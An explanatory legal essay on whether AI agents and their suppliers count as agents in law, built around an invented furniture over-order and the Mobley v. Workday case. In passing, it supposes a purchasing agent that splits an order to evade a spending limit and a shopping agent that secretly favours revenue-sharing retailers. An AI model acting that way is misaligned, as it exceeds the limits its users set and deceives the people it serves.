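# Agency and employment law applied to AI agents

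## Agency, employment and the companies behind an AI agent

Under agency law, one person's acts can count as another's. When a shop manager orders stock, for example, the owner must pay for it, even if the owner has never heard of the supplier. Related rules make employers pay for harm that their employees do at work. AI agents are software that carries out a given goal with little supervision, and businesses now use them to order goods, book travel, answer customers and write code. Lawyers have turned to these older rules to work out who must honour the deals this software makes and who must pay for the damage it does.

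Agency rules long predate the modern company. Westbrook (2024), in *From Fidelity to Precarity*, finds versions of them in Roman family law and in the customs of medieval merchants. English judges first used agency ideas in contract cases, and in the 1690s Chief Justice Holt extended them to torts, which are civil wrongs such as negligence and fraud. The doctrine then developed alongside the corporation, which has traditionally made its contracts through human beings. Between the 1850s and the 1880s, American courts held railroad companies responsible for employees' wrongs ranging from driving on the wrong track to securities fraud.

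Judges built the law of agency in the United States case by case, and no single federal statute governs it. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practising lawyers and academics, has summarised it in three Restatements, dated 1933, 1958 and 2006. A Restatement is not law, but Westbrook notes that courts widely follow the latest one. English lawyers have no Restatement and rely on a treatise now in its twenty-third edition.

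### Agency

The standard definition is section 1.01 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006). Agency arises when one person, the principal, shows assent to another person's acting "on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control", and that other person, the agent, agrees to do so. Each part of the definition does some work:

- **Assent by both sides.** Nobody becomes an agent, or acquires one, without agreeing to it. The agreement need not be a signed document. Kleinberger (2011), in *Introductory Concepts in the Law of Agency*, describes the consent as formal or informal, express or implied.
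- **Action on the principal's behalf.** The agent does the principal's business, not the agent's own. A wholesaler who buys chairs and resells them to a shop is trading for itself, even if the shop asked for exactly those chairs.
- **The principal's control.** The principal keeps the right to give instructions, to judge how well the agent is doing and to end the arrangement. A principal who seldom uses that right still has it.

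The definition also calls the relationship "fiduciary", which means the agent must put the principal's interests ahead of the agent's own in everything connected with the job.

Agency usually involves three parties, because the point of having an agent is to deal with someone else, whom lawyers call the third party. DeMott and Tan (2025), in *An Overview of Agency Doctrine*, divide the legal consequences into inward-looking ones, between principal and agent, and outward-looking ones, between the principal and third parties. Suppose a gallery sends a buyer to an auction. If the buyer makes the winning bid for the gallery, the gallery owes the auction house the money, which is an outward consequence. An inward consequence is that the buyer may not secretly bid for the same painting on her own account. Both can apply even if the gallery and the buyer never discussed them, which is one reason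 DeMott and Tan treat agency as a subject of its own and not a branch of contract.

Many people who work for others are not agents in this sense, and many things called agents do not meet the definition. In an English case of 1897, Lord Herschell complained that "No word is more commonly and constantly abused than the word 'agent'" (quoted in Kolt (2026), *Governing AI Agents*). In computer science, an agent is roughly anything that acts. Economists write of a "principal-agent problem" wherever one person relies on another whose aims may differ and whose work is hard to watch. This idea is broader than the legal one and includes shareholders and company directors, whom the Restatement does not regard as principals and agents. The word "agent" in a product's name therefore does not determine its legal status, and whether software can be a legal agent at all is a separate question.

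### Employees and independent contractors

Every principal has some control over an agent, but an employer has more. When the question is who pays for a tort, the American Law Institute counts an agent as an employee if the principal directs, or has the right to direct, the "manner and means" of the work. A client can tell a lawyer to settle a case and for how much, but usually cannot dictate how the lawyer runs the office or drafts the papers, so the lawyer is the client's agent but not the client's employee. The *Restatement of the Law (Second) Agency* (1958) used the older words "master" and "servant" and looked to control over the worker's "physical conduct".

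An independent contractor agrees to produce a result and decides how to produce it. Open Casebook's *Vicarious Liability* illustrates the difference between an employee and a contractor with two people in the same store. The owner sets the clerk's hours and pay and tells the clerk how to do the job. The electrician who comes to fix the lights sets his own hours and fees, uses his own tools and decides how to do the work.

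The distinction matters because it often decides who pays an injured stranger. Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for torts that employees commit within the scope of their employment, even if the employer did nothing wrong. This liability does not generally extend to independent contractors. If the clerk carelessly drops a box on a customer, the customer can sue the store. If the electrician carelessly leaves a live wire hanging, the customer must generally sue the electrician, unless the store was itself at fault. Gabison and Xian (2025) point out in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* that a principal who takes too little care in choosing or supervising a worker can be liable for that carelessness.

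An agent with authority to buy can commit the principal to a purchase whether or not the agent is an employee. A business may therefore have to honour a broker's deal but not be liable for the broker's careless driving on the way to make it. The term "independent contractor" is untidy because it covers lawyers and brokers, who are often agents, as well as electricians, who usually are not. The Restatement of 2006 dropped it, partly because its opposite is not always "employee", as the law professor Gordon Smith observed in a comment reported in *good bye independent contractor* (2007). Courts still use it, and it remains the most convenient name for someone whose methods the customer does not control.

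It can be hard to tell an employee from an independent contractor even when the worker is human. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Community for Creative Non-Violence et al. v. Reid* (1989), a Washington group that worked to end homelessness had orally commissioned a statue from the sculptor James Earl Reid. Reid worked in his own studio in Baltimore, and members of the group visited several times to check his progress. The Court held that he was an independent contractor, so the group did not own the copyright simply by having hired him. Three years later, in a case about employee benefits, the Court described a test that begins with the right to control the "manner and means" of the work and adds twelve other factors, none of them decisive, according to FindLaw's *Recent Decisions in Vizcaino v. Microsoft Corp. Redefine the Term "Employee"*. The test varies with the statute or rule at issue.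 For vicarious liability, some courts have kept control as the main factor. *Engler v. Gulf Interstate Engineering, Inc. and the Role of Control* describes how Arizona's Supreme Court adopted the Restatement's version of the test to clear up inconsistencies in its earlier cases.

### What an AI agent is

An AI agent is software built on an AI model, usually a language model, that can take actions as well as produce text. Kolt describes three additions that turn a model into an agent. Planning lets the system break a large task into smaller ones. Memory lets it store information outside the model and retrieve what it needs. Tools let it use other software through an API, an interface between programs. With the right tools, an agent can search the web, read a company's records or make a payment. An agent told to restock a warehouse might look up past orders, estimate demand, write to a supplier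 and commit to a price, checking the result of each step before choosing the next.

A spreadsheet user specifies an operation for the program to perform, while the user of an AI agent specifies an outcome. Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, treat this change in the level of delegation as the defining one: "the human specifies ends, and the system chooses means." The change also makes the system's behaviour harder to list in advance. Earlier software agents, such as automated trading systems, had a finite set of possible responses, even if the set was too large to test in full (Desai and Riedl, *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, 2026), but an agent built on a language model has no such set.

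### The Hale Furniture order

The rest of the discussion uses an invented case. Hale Furniture, a retailer, pays a company called Brightdesk for a purchasing agent. Brightdesk built the agent on a model that belongs to another company, Corvid. A Hale employee types, "Restock the oak chairs before the sale, as usual." Hale's past orders were for 100 chairs at $90 each. The agent orders 1,000 from a manufacturer, Tolland Mills.

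Real agents have made similar errors. Desai and Riedl cite a Washington Post columnist whose shopping agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs, and an experiment in which Anthropic had its Claude model run a small office shop, where it turned down good offers, sold goods at a loss and stocked up on tungsten cubes.

A human purchasing clerk who made Hale's mistake would have one employer, but several companies influence what the software does.

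| Role | What it supplies or decides | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trains and owns the underlying model | Corvid |
| Vendor | Builds the agent around the model and writes its standing instructions | Brightdesk |
| Deployer | Puts the agent to work and gives it access to accounts and records | Hale Furniture |
| Person giving the instruction | States the goal | Hale's employee |
| Tool suppliers | Run the connected services, such as email, stock records and payments | The companies behind the services the agent uses |
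| Third party | Deals with the agent or suffers harm from it | Tolland Mills |

The split between Brightdesk and Corvid is typical of the market. Gabison and Xian found that companies selling agents mostly get their models from outside providers or adapt open-source ones. The chain can be longer, if one company trains the model and another runs it on its servers, or shorter, if a model developer sells its own agent directly to businesses.

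Control over the agent is divided along this chain, and Hale cannot easily see how. Corvid sets the model's general tendencies through training. Brightdesk adds a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives along with the user's input) and decides which tools the agent can use and when it must stop for approval. Hale's employee supplies only nine words, and Cheong and colleagues stress that a user cannot see or change most of the other layers. Those layers may also serve someone else's interests. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a shopping agent whose maker uses prompts and tool connections that the shopper never sees to make it favour retailers that share revenue with the maker. Nothing in the Hale case suggests that Brightdesk did this with Tolland, but Hale would have trouble finding out if it had.

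The contracts also do not match who influences the AI agent's actions. Hale has a contract with Brightdesk, and Brightdesk has one with Corvid, but Hale probably has none with Corvid, even though Corvid's model interpreted the instruction. The employee who typed the instruction is Hale's agent in the ordinary legal sense, so if placing such orders is part of her job, her words count as Hale's.

The order raises four questions.

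**Is Hale bound?** At the usual price, 1,000 chairs cost $90,000, but Hale expected to spend $9,000. Tolland received what looked like an order from a genuine customer, though if it had also filled the earlier orders, the tenfold jump might have given it reason to check. Some businesses choose to absorb such errors. Desai and Riedl mention a company founder who honoured the prices his or her AI tools had misquoted to customers.

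**Did the agent disobey?** The employee named no quantity. "As usual" could mean the usual number of chairs, or the usual supplier and routine, with the coming sale as a reason to order more. The agent had past orders to go by and could have asked the employee.

**Which company answers for harm?** If Hale is bound, it has 900 chairs it did not want and will look for someone to blame. If Hale is not bound, Tolland may have bought timber and turned away other customers for nothing. The cause might be how Corvid's model read the sentence, Brightdesk's failure to build in an approval step, or Hale's decision to let the agent spend without a limit. Yao (2026) explains in *Acting with AI* that such harm is difficult for tort law because the user may not have fully chosen the steps that led to it, and the developer may not have specifically foreseen them.

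Unlike a human clerk, who has wages and perhaps savings and could in principle be sued, the purchasing agent owns nothing. A claimant therefore has to seek payment from one of the companies behind it, and the company most at fault may have few assets or a contract that limits what it owes.

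## Whether the software or its supplier is an agent in law

Under present law, Hale's purchasing software is almost certainly not Hale's agent in the legal sense. The software's supplier, Brightdesk, could be, depending on what the customer has handed over to it. A long-running discrimination case in California has become the main test of when a supplier is an agent.

### The software against the definition

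Only a person can be an agent. In law, a person is anyone or anything that can hold rights and owe duties, including companies and governments as well as human beings. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) carries the abstract of a paper in which Shruti Rajagopalan also lists Hindu idols, rivers and the waqf, an Islamic endowment. Being nonhuman would therefore not by itself disqualify software. But idols and rivers have their status because a legal system gave it to them, and Rajagopalan points out that human officeholders act for them, whom a court can find, question and replace. AI agents, by contrast, act for themselves in practice and have no legal status.

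An agent must also agree to act, and under the Restatement a person may accept the role simply by doing the requested work. A human clerk's work amounts to consent because the clerk could have declined and, by going ahead, takes on duties to the employer. Hale's software does not consent in this way when it places an order. Some AI models do refuse some requests, which looks a little like declining, but they cannot take on the duties. Adrian McCullagh of the University of Queensland argues this in an article whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *McCullagh on Silicon Agents* (2026). After comparing the law of the United Kingdom, Australia and the United States, McCullagh concludes that "AI agent" is a technological label and not an accurate legal one. Without legal personality, a system cannot give legal assent, hold property or owe a fiduciary's obligations. Software's inability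 to assent therefore follows mostly from its lack of personhood.

Software meets the control requirement much better. Hale can cap its spending, cut off its access to email or stop it halfway through a job. Desai and Riedl argue that ordinary software engineering addresses several of agency law's concerns in a different, and arguably better, way than the law does when it disciplines a human agent. One of their examples is client-server architecture, in which one program must ask another for whatever it needs. A payment server can reject an order that exceeds a $10,000 limit, whereas a clerk could ignore the limit and face the consequences later.

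The control has to belong to the principal, but Hale controls the spending cap and not Corvid's training or Brightdesk's standing instructions. The Regulatory Review makes the same point about the shopping agent that secretly favours certain retailers, arguing that agency law presumes a clean delegation from principal to agent, which a developer's hidden influence contradicts. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) similarly concludes that computer scientists' and lawyers' ideas of an agent match only in part, although both groups worry about agents with incomplete instructions.

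### Programs as instrumentalities

In comment e to section 1.04 of the 2006 Restatement, the American Law Institute said that animals and inanimate objects cannot be principals or agents, because both must be able to hold rights and owe duties. It treated software the same way: "At present, computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them." An instrumentality is a tool whose effects the law attributes to the person using it. If a program malfunctions, even in a way that neither its designer nor its user expected, the user's legal position is the same as if any other equipment had malfunctioned.

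The words "at present" leave room for change, but the reasoning around them suggests a change in the law rather than an improvement in software. The Institute excluded programs because they lacked legal capacity. On that reasoning, a program that negotiates better than any human buyer is no closer to being an agent than a vending machine is, until a legislature or a court gives it the capacity to owe duties. Courts are also free to depart from the comment, since the Restatement is not law.

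Deborah DeMott, the Restatement's sole Reporter (its drafter), returned to the question in *When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency* (2026). According to Mik's review of that article, *A Warning on Agentic AI* (2026), DeMott accepts that agentic AI can complete tasks without continuous supervision, but still regards it as "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user" and not as the legal agent of either. DeMott also warns that people who borrow selectively from agency law may detach its terms from the detailed rules that give them meaning.

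Mik agrees that software does not meet the definition, and argues that an agent must have assets of its own because it can be liable for losses. This goes too far if it means that agents must be able to pay. A penniless clerk can be an agent because the clerk can still owe money, and claimants often find that human agents cannot pay what they owe.

Calling the software an instrumentality does not settle who its user is. The Institute's phrase, "the persons who use them", is easy to apply when one business runs one program on its own machine. Hale uses the purchasing agent in the everyday sense, but Brightdesk runs it and sends each request to Corvid's model, so all three companies could be said to use some part of it. DeMott distinguishes the developer who creates the tool from the user who deploys it, which makes Hale the natural answer for the chair order. That distinction does not settle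 how the three companies should share the loss.

### Arguments for treating software as an agent

The best-known case against the tool view is *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), in which the philosopher Samir Chopra and the lawyer Laurence White argued that the law could treat a program as the legal agent of the business that operates it. They were mainly concerned with contracts. If a program is only a tool, its operator is responsible for every deal it makes, including deals the operator never wanted and could not have foreseen. Agency law would let a court ask whether the program had authority to make the deal, which would leave some of the risk with the other party.

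Chopra and White answered the objection about personhood by pointing to slaves in ancient Rome, who were not legal persons yet made contracts that their owners had to honour. Modern law also lets people who lack full capacity to make their own contracts, such as minors, act as agents for others. These precedents show that a legal system can give someone the power to bind another without giving them the full set of rights and duties. They are weaker evidence that American law already does this for software. A minor is a legal person and can agree to take a job, and Roman law had specific remedies for slaves' dealings. The tool view is also somewhat less harsh than Chopra and White's contrast suggests, since ordinary contract law can release a buyer when the seller knew that the order was a mistake.

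Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, starts from injuries instead of contracts and compares AI systems to servants whose masters are liable for the harm the servants cause. Lior calls AI systems "judgment-proof" agents because a victim could never collect damages from them. On this view, the human or company behind the system is liable instead, even if that person or company was not at fault. Calling the system an agent in this sense gives it no rights or obligations. Lior describes AI agents as "merely a device in the hands of the principal", which is close to DeMott's instrumentality.

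DeMott and Lior disagree largely about method. DeMott asks whether the software meets the definition of an agent. Lior thinks that choosing a legal analogy is a policy decision, which should follow from the purpose of the rule. For accidents, that purpose is to compensate victims and to put pressure on whoever can prevent the harm. An AI system does not respond to the threat of a damages award, and a victim can do little to protect herself from the system, so Lior puts the pressure on the principal. Lior concludes by the same reasoning that the rival analogies, to products, animals and even slaves, all reduce to a principal, an agent and a victim.

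Lior quotes Judge Benjamin Cardozo's 1926 warning that "Metaphors in law are to be narrowly watched", which applies to this argument too. If the aim is to make businesses pay for AI accidents without proof of fault, a legislature could require that directly, without deciding whether the software resembles a servant. The comparison is useful mainly to a judge who has no such statute and needs an existing doctrine.

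Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, try to keep the practical benefits of agency law without claiming that software is a person. They observe that courts have never needed direct access to anyone's mind to find intent. Courts infer it from conduct, and they attribute employees' intentions to companies, which have no minds. Gervais and Nay would therefore separate an AI system's legal status from the attribution of its conduct. The system would be a "non-personal agent", and its acts would count as those of identifiable human principals under existing rules on agency, employers, companies and electronic contracting. Gervais and Nay also propose factors for deciding when a court should treat AI conduct as intentional for a particular purpose.

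This proposal avoids the objection that software cannot own property or be sued, because it requires neither. DeMott's objection about terminology still applies, since "non-personal agent" is a contradiction in the Restatement's terms. A lawyer who accepted the rest of the proposal could call the software an instrumentality instead. Some writers use agency law more loosely still. Kolt, for example, uses it with the economics of delegation as a framework for identifying the problems that AI agents create, which does not depend on the software's legal status.

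### What depends on the software's status

In this debate, DeMott, Lior, and Gervais and Nay all expect the people and companies behind the software to pay, not the software itself. They would reach the same result for an ordinary purchase. Whether they treat the software as a tool or an agent matters more when something goes wrong.

| Situation | If the software is a tool | If courts treat it like a legal agent |
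|---|---|---|
| It orders the usual 100 chairs | Hale owes the price | Hale owes the price |
| It orders 1,000 chairs | The order counts as Hale's own, subject to the ordinary rules on mistakes | Hale owes the price if the order was within the agent's actual or apparent authority |
| It processes a report that the chairs are unsafe, which no employee reads | Hale does not automatically have that knowledge | Hale may have that knowledge in law |
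| It harms a stranger | The stranger usually has to prove carelessness or a defective product | A principal in an employer's position may have to pay without being at fault |

The gap is widest when software harms strangers. Lior prefers the agency comparison because it allows for strict liability, meaning liability without proof of fault. If the software is treated as a tool, a careful business may owe nothing for the damage its software did. McCullagh finds such a gap where a criminal hacks or manipulates an AI system. The developer or deployer would ordinarily be liable only if its own conduct, such as poor security, had contributed to the risk, so the victim might recover nothing. To address this, McCullagh considers strict liability by statute or compulsory insurance rather than reclassifying the software.

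Mik doubts that agency adds much for contracts. DeMott would still use apparent authority against a business that presents a tool to outsiders as an agent. Mik replies that if the software is a tool, its user is already responsible, and that a customer dealing with a company's chatbot may not think of it as separate from the company.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

A supplier such as Brightdesk is a company, so it is a legal person that can agree to act for a customer and that a court can order to pay. The leading case on whether a software supplier can be its customers' agent involves Workday, which sells businesses personnel software, including tools that screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, says that he applied for more than 100 jobs with companies using those tools and that all of them rejected him. He had a finance degree and experience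 in finance, IT support and customer service. One of the jobs, at Hewlett Packard, was much like the one he was already doing there on contract. He applied for another at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later.

In February 2023 Mobley sued Workday but none of the employers. He relied on three federal statutes that forbid discrimination based on race, age and disability. They apply to an "employer", which Congress defined to include "any agent" of an employer. Workday said it was a software vendor and the statutes did not cover it. The court dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 but allowed him to amend it.

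That July, Judge Rita Lin held in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024) that a company can be an employer's agent under these statutes if the employer has delegated to it a function that employers traditionally perform. Federal appeals courts elsewhere had already taken this approach. In a 1982 case, employers had left their retirement benefits to an outside administrator, which was liable as their agent for using mortality tables that produced higher payments for men. Mobley alleged that Workday's customers had similarly delegated the job of rejecting applicants or moving them forward, and Lin found that allegation plausible. The quick rejection in the middle of the night supported it, because it suggested that no human had made the decision.

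Workday's use of AI made no difference, because Lin found nothing in the statutes that distinguishes "delegating functions to an automated agent versus a live human one". She reasoned that otherwise the benefits administrator could have escaped liability by selling employers a program that calculated lower payments for women, instead of doing the calculations itself.

Lin did not hold that every software company is an agent. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and remove everyone over forty, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because its product takes no part in deciding whom to hire. An email provider that delivers the rejections is not an agent either. According to Mobley, Workday's tools were different because they recommended some candidates and rejected others, rather than only applying the employers' own criteria.

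She also tested Workday's position with a hypothetical in which a vendor secretly designs a tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges, and employers unknowingly buy it. Workday's lawyer conceded that an employer would have to know what was happening to be liable for intentional discrimination. If the vendor were not liable as an agent, it seemed nobody would be.

Lin dismissed Mobley's claim that Workday was an employment agency, because he had found the job advertisements himself and Workday had not recruited him. She also dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. The surviving federal claims were for disparate impact, meaning that a practice disproportionately disadvantages one group, whatever the intention. At that stage a judge has to assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so Lin did not decide whether Workday's tools had discriminated against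 anyone.

Lin concluded that Workday, the defendant, was adequately alleged to be "an agent of its client-employers". She did not recognise the AI system itself as a legal agent, though headlines about the case and her own phrase "automated agent" can give that impression. The software was the means by which the company did the work. This fits DeMott's view, since a legal agent can use an instrumentality just as a principal can.

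### The case since 2024

In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which people with similar claims can choose to join. According to *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026), Workday had disclosed that the software processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. In July Lin extended the collective to features from HiredScore, which Workday had bought in 2024, over Workday's objection that HiredScore's product ran on a separate platform.

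More plaintiffs and claims followed, including claims under California's employment discrimination law. Workday argued that it could be liable under that law only if its customers were. Lin rejected this argument in June 2026, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. An agent in Workday's position is directly liable for its own part in the regulated activity, so the plaintiffs do not need to prove a case against each employer first. Law360 reported that in July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately on whether job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination statute.

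On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Judge Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for wider class actions covering race, sex, age and disability. In its filings, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court could judge agency only job by job. It also says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the people who joined. By its account, the plaintiffs reported the same rejections or silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

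Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. If she accepts the job-by-job argument, the legal theory could survive but be of little use to most applicants, because they would have to sue one at a time. No court has yet weighed evidence and decided whether Workday was anyone's agent.

### Whether the customer controls the supplier

The July 2024 ruling leaves unclear how control bears on agency. The Restatement requires an agent to act subject to the principal's control, but Lin's discussion of agency does not cite it, and she counted a lack of control in favour of liability. An earlier appeals decision had held that individual supervisors were not personally liable under these statutes, partly because an employer that has to pay damages will soon correct its own staff. Lin replied that nobody had alleged that Workday's customers controlled Workday or its tools that tightly, so holding Workday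 liable would not be redundant.

Chang tries to give the ruling a stronger basis in common law. When Congress uses a common-law word without defining it, the Supreme Court presumes it has its common-law meaning, and Chang takes the meaning of "agent" from the Restatement. An employer that uses Workday cannot inspect the scoring rules or watch each decision. But a principal need not control an agent's professional judgment, and a right of control survives even if the principal never uses it. According to Chang, employers keep that right because they can reconfigure or disable features, audit the results, override a decision or end the contract. The customer hands over the moment-to-moment decisions but keeps the power to intervene, an arrangement Chang calls "Functional Control Inversion."

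Some of these powers are only weak evidence that the customer is a principal. Any customer can end a contract with a supplier, and a business does not become the principal of its electricity company by threatening to switch. Under the Restatement, a principal differs from an ordinary customer in having the power to give instructions while the work is going on. The powers to reconfigure the software and override its decisions are much closer to that. Workday's recent filings may even help Chang. Workday argues that its customers' situations are too varied for a class action because each customer switches on and configures the features for itself, which is some evidence that the customers have control.

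Chang's argument also has a political purpose. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal body that enforces these statutes, supported Mobley's agency theory in 2024 but withdrew its guidance on AI in hiring in January 2025. Between those two events, the Supreme Court ended courts' deference to regulators' readings of ambiguous statutes. Chang argues that neither change undermines the agency theory, because Lin relied on the words of the statutes and on earlier cases, not on the Commission's views.

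To separate agents from mere suppliers of tools, Chang asks how much weight the product carries in the decision:

- **The product rejects applicants before a human sees them.** The supplier is an agent.
- **The product only stores or retrieves applications.** The supplier is not an agent, whatever the employer does with the results.
- **The product makes recommendations to a recruiter.** The answer depends on practice. If recruiters almost never depart from the recommendations, their formal right to do so does not save the supplier.
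- **A developer publishes a model, and an employer runs it without the developer's involvement.** The developer is not an agent, because the employer has delegated nothing to it.

Chang applies the same test to *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia defamation case that OpenAI won in 2025. A journalist asked ChatGPT a question, received a false answer and realised within about ninety minutes that it was false. Chang argues that the journalist had not delegated any decision to OpenAI.

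The test is easy to understand but may be hard to apply to products that make recommendations, because recruiters at one company may defer to a score that recruiters at another ignore. Workday makes a similar argument for judging agency job by job. Chang would let plaintiffs begin with indirect evidence, such as a vendor's advertising that its product saves recruiters time, or statistics showing that nobody below a certain score gets an interview.

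California later adopted a similar rule in regulations that took effect in October 2025. They define an employer's "agent" to include a person who carries out a traditional employer function on the employer's behalf, even if an automated system does some or all of the work. The regulators, like Lin, treated the person as the agent and the system as the method. Chang describes Lin, the regulators and the plaintiffs' lawyers as independent of one another and sees strong evidence in their agreement. The agreement is weaker evidence than Chang suggests, because the regulators finished their text after Lin's ruling and the lawyers already had the ruling when they wrote their latest complaint.

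### Suppliers of agents that buy and pay

*Mobley* depends on statutes that expressly mention agents. No such statute covers Hale's chairs, so Brightdesk would have to meet the ordinary common-law definition of an agent. Stern and Greenwood argue in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, a January 2025 article for Stanford's CodeX centre, that a supplier in its position might meet it. They write about AI agents that spend money or make contracts for customers. They think the software is not a legal agent, but the company that operates it may be. A court would look at how the customer set up the service and what terms it accepted.

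The argument fits Brightdesk fairly well. Brightdesk agreed to provide a purchasing service, the purchases are for Hale, and Hale can give new instructions while the work is under way. The argument would fit badly if Brightdesk had sold Hale a program to run on Hale's own computers and had no further part in the purchases. It fits Corvid even worse, because Hale has delegated nothing to Corvid and has no contract with it.

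If Brightdesk is Hale's agent, it owes Hale a fiduciary duty of loyalty, which is far more than software companies usually promise. Taking a secret commission from Tolland, for example, would breach that duty even if the contract did not mention commissions. Stern and Greenwood report that some suppliers already declare an agency relationship in their terms, and they suggest that accepting some of these duties could help a supplier win customers' trust. A supplier could also pay another company to act as the customer's agent, much as some online businesses use a "merchant of record" to take on part of the legal responsibility for a sale.

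They also suggest that suppliers who want to avoid the duties might structure the relationship so that they are independent contractors. Calling the supplier an independent contractor would not be enough, because some independent contractors are agents too, and under the Restatement the facts of a relationship count for more than the name the parties give it. Brightdesk would do better to change what it does, for instance by having the software prepare orders that a Hale employee then approves and sends. Chang's point about recruiters would still apply if the employee approved every order without reading it, because Brightdesk would in practice still be choosing what Hale bought.

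## When an AI agent's acts bind the business that uses it

Tolland Mills wants Hale Furniture to take and pay for 1,000 chairs. It could argue from agency law that Hale's purchasing software had authority to place the order, or that Hale approved the order afterwards. It could also argue, without relying on agency law, that an order from Hale's software is Hale's own order. The agency arguments require a court to treat the software like a legal agent, which the Restatement does not do, but agency law's categories are still useful for sorting the evidence. The last argument rests on statutes in force in nearly every American state.

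### Actual authority

An agent has actual authority to do what it reasonably believes the principal wants, judging by what the principal has said and done. For software, a court would presumably ask what a reasonable agent with the same information would have concluded. Actual authority can be express or implied. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit suggests that an AI agent's express authority could come from a user's commands, settings and permission toggles. Implied authority could come from the nature of the task, or from the user having repeatedly let the agent do that kind of task without stepping in.

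A spending limit does not authorize an agent to make every purchase that falls under it. Suppose Hale's settings let the software spend up to $100,000 on an order without asking anyone. Tolland would point out that 1,000 chairs cost only $90,000. But the limit does not give the software permission to buy that many chairs, just as a $100,000 limit on a company card does not give an employee permission to spend that much on chairs.

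Past orders are better evidence, but each side can describe them differently. If the software placed the earlier orders, Tolland would say that Hale had let it restock oak chairs many times, while Hale would say that it had let the software buy 100 chairs at a time. The outcome then depends largely on how an agent should read "as usual", which is a separate problem. Hale's case would be easier if the limit were lower, say $20,000, and the software got around it by splitting the purchase into five orders of 200 chairs. The software would then have had no actual authority to buy all 1,000.

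### Apparent authority

Tolland cannot see Hale's settings. Apparent authority protects outsiders in that position because it depends on what the principal has shown the third party. Thomson Geer's *Agency reimagined* (2026) gives the Australian rule that a company's internal limits on an agent's authority do not affect outsiders who have not heard of them. American law has the same rule.

If Hale had told Tolland that Hale's purchasing system would place its orders, and had then paid for several, Tolland could reasonably believe that the system was authorized to buy chairs. Tolland would have less reason to believe that the system was authorized to buy ten times the usual number. The increase would look less odd if Tolland knew about the coming sale or if Hale's orders had always varied widely. Tolland's argument would fail if Hale had warned it that any order over $20,000 needed a manager's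 signature.

An agent cannot create apparent authority just by claiming to have it. Suppose Tolland wrote to the ordering address to ask whether Hale wanted 1,000 chairs, and the software answered yes. If the software is an agent, that answer alone would not establish apparent authority, because it came from the agent and not from Hale. If the software is only a tool, the answer is Hale's own message, and Tolland can rely on it much more safely. Hale would therefore be better off on this point if the software were an agent.

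### Ratification

A principal can also approve an unauthorised act afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. Frankfurt Kurnit describes it as knowingly accepting the benefits of the act. If Hale's managers discover the error when the trucks arrive and put all 1,000 chairs on sale anyway, Hale has to pay for them. Hale cannot ratify the order for only 100 chairs, because ratification must cover the whole transaction. To keep only 100, it would need a new agreement with Tolland.

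Automation makes the knowledge requirement harder to apply. The same software might confirm the delivery and pay the invoice before any human at Hale sees either. Hale should not lose its right to object merely because the program that made the mistake also paid the invoice. If a manager noticed the payment and said nothing for a month, Tolland would have a much better argument that Hale had lost that right.

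If there was neither authority nor ratification, Tolland could usually sue a human clerk who had placed the order, but it cannot sue the software.

### Contracts made by programs

The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA), a 1999 model statute from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, offers Tolland a simpler route. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, the District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted it. New York's statute does not mention electronic agents, though Proskauer thinks the state's courts might use federal law to fill the gap.

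UETA defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to begin or respond to a transaction "without review or action by an individual". The official comments describe it as a tool, despite the name. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". The West Virginia Legislature's *Automated transaction* uses the same words. The rule is meant to prevent a business from escaping a contract by saying that no human intended it. According to the comments, "the requisite intention flows from the programing and use of the machine."

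Section 9 of UETA attributes an electronic message to a person if it was that person's act, which, according to the comments, includes acts of the person's electronic agent. One example in the comments, a computer programmed to order goods when it receives certain stock information, is close to Hale's case. But under section 9 the legal effect of the message depends on the circumstances, any agreement between the parties and other law. UETA therefore helps Tolland show that the order came from Hale, but what Hale owes depends on ordinary contract law.

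The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 is less helpful. Under the text on Justia, a contract does not lose its force solely because an electronic agent helped make it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The Act does not specify when an action meets that condition.

UETA's drafters assumed that an electronic agent could act only within its preset programming, but they foresaw software able to "act autonomously, and not just automatically" and left courts to adapt the definition. Proskauer also notes that the person who programs an AI tool and the person who uses it may want different things, as with the shopping agent that favours certain retailers, but doubts that this would be enough to move responsibility for a purchase from the user to the developer. Corvid and Brightdesk did most of what could count as programming Hale's software, and Hale only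 used it.

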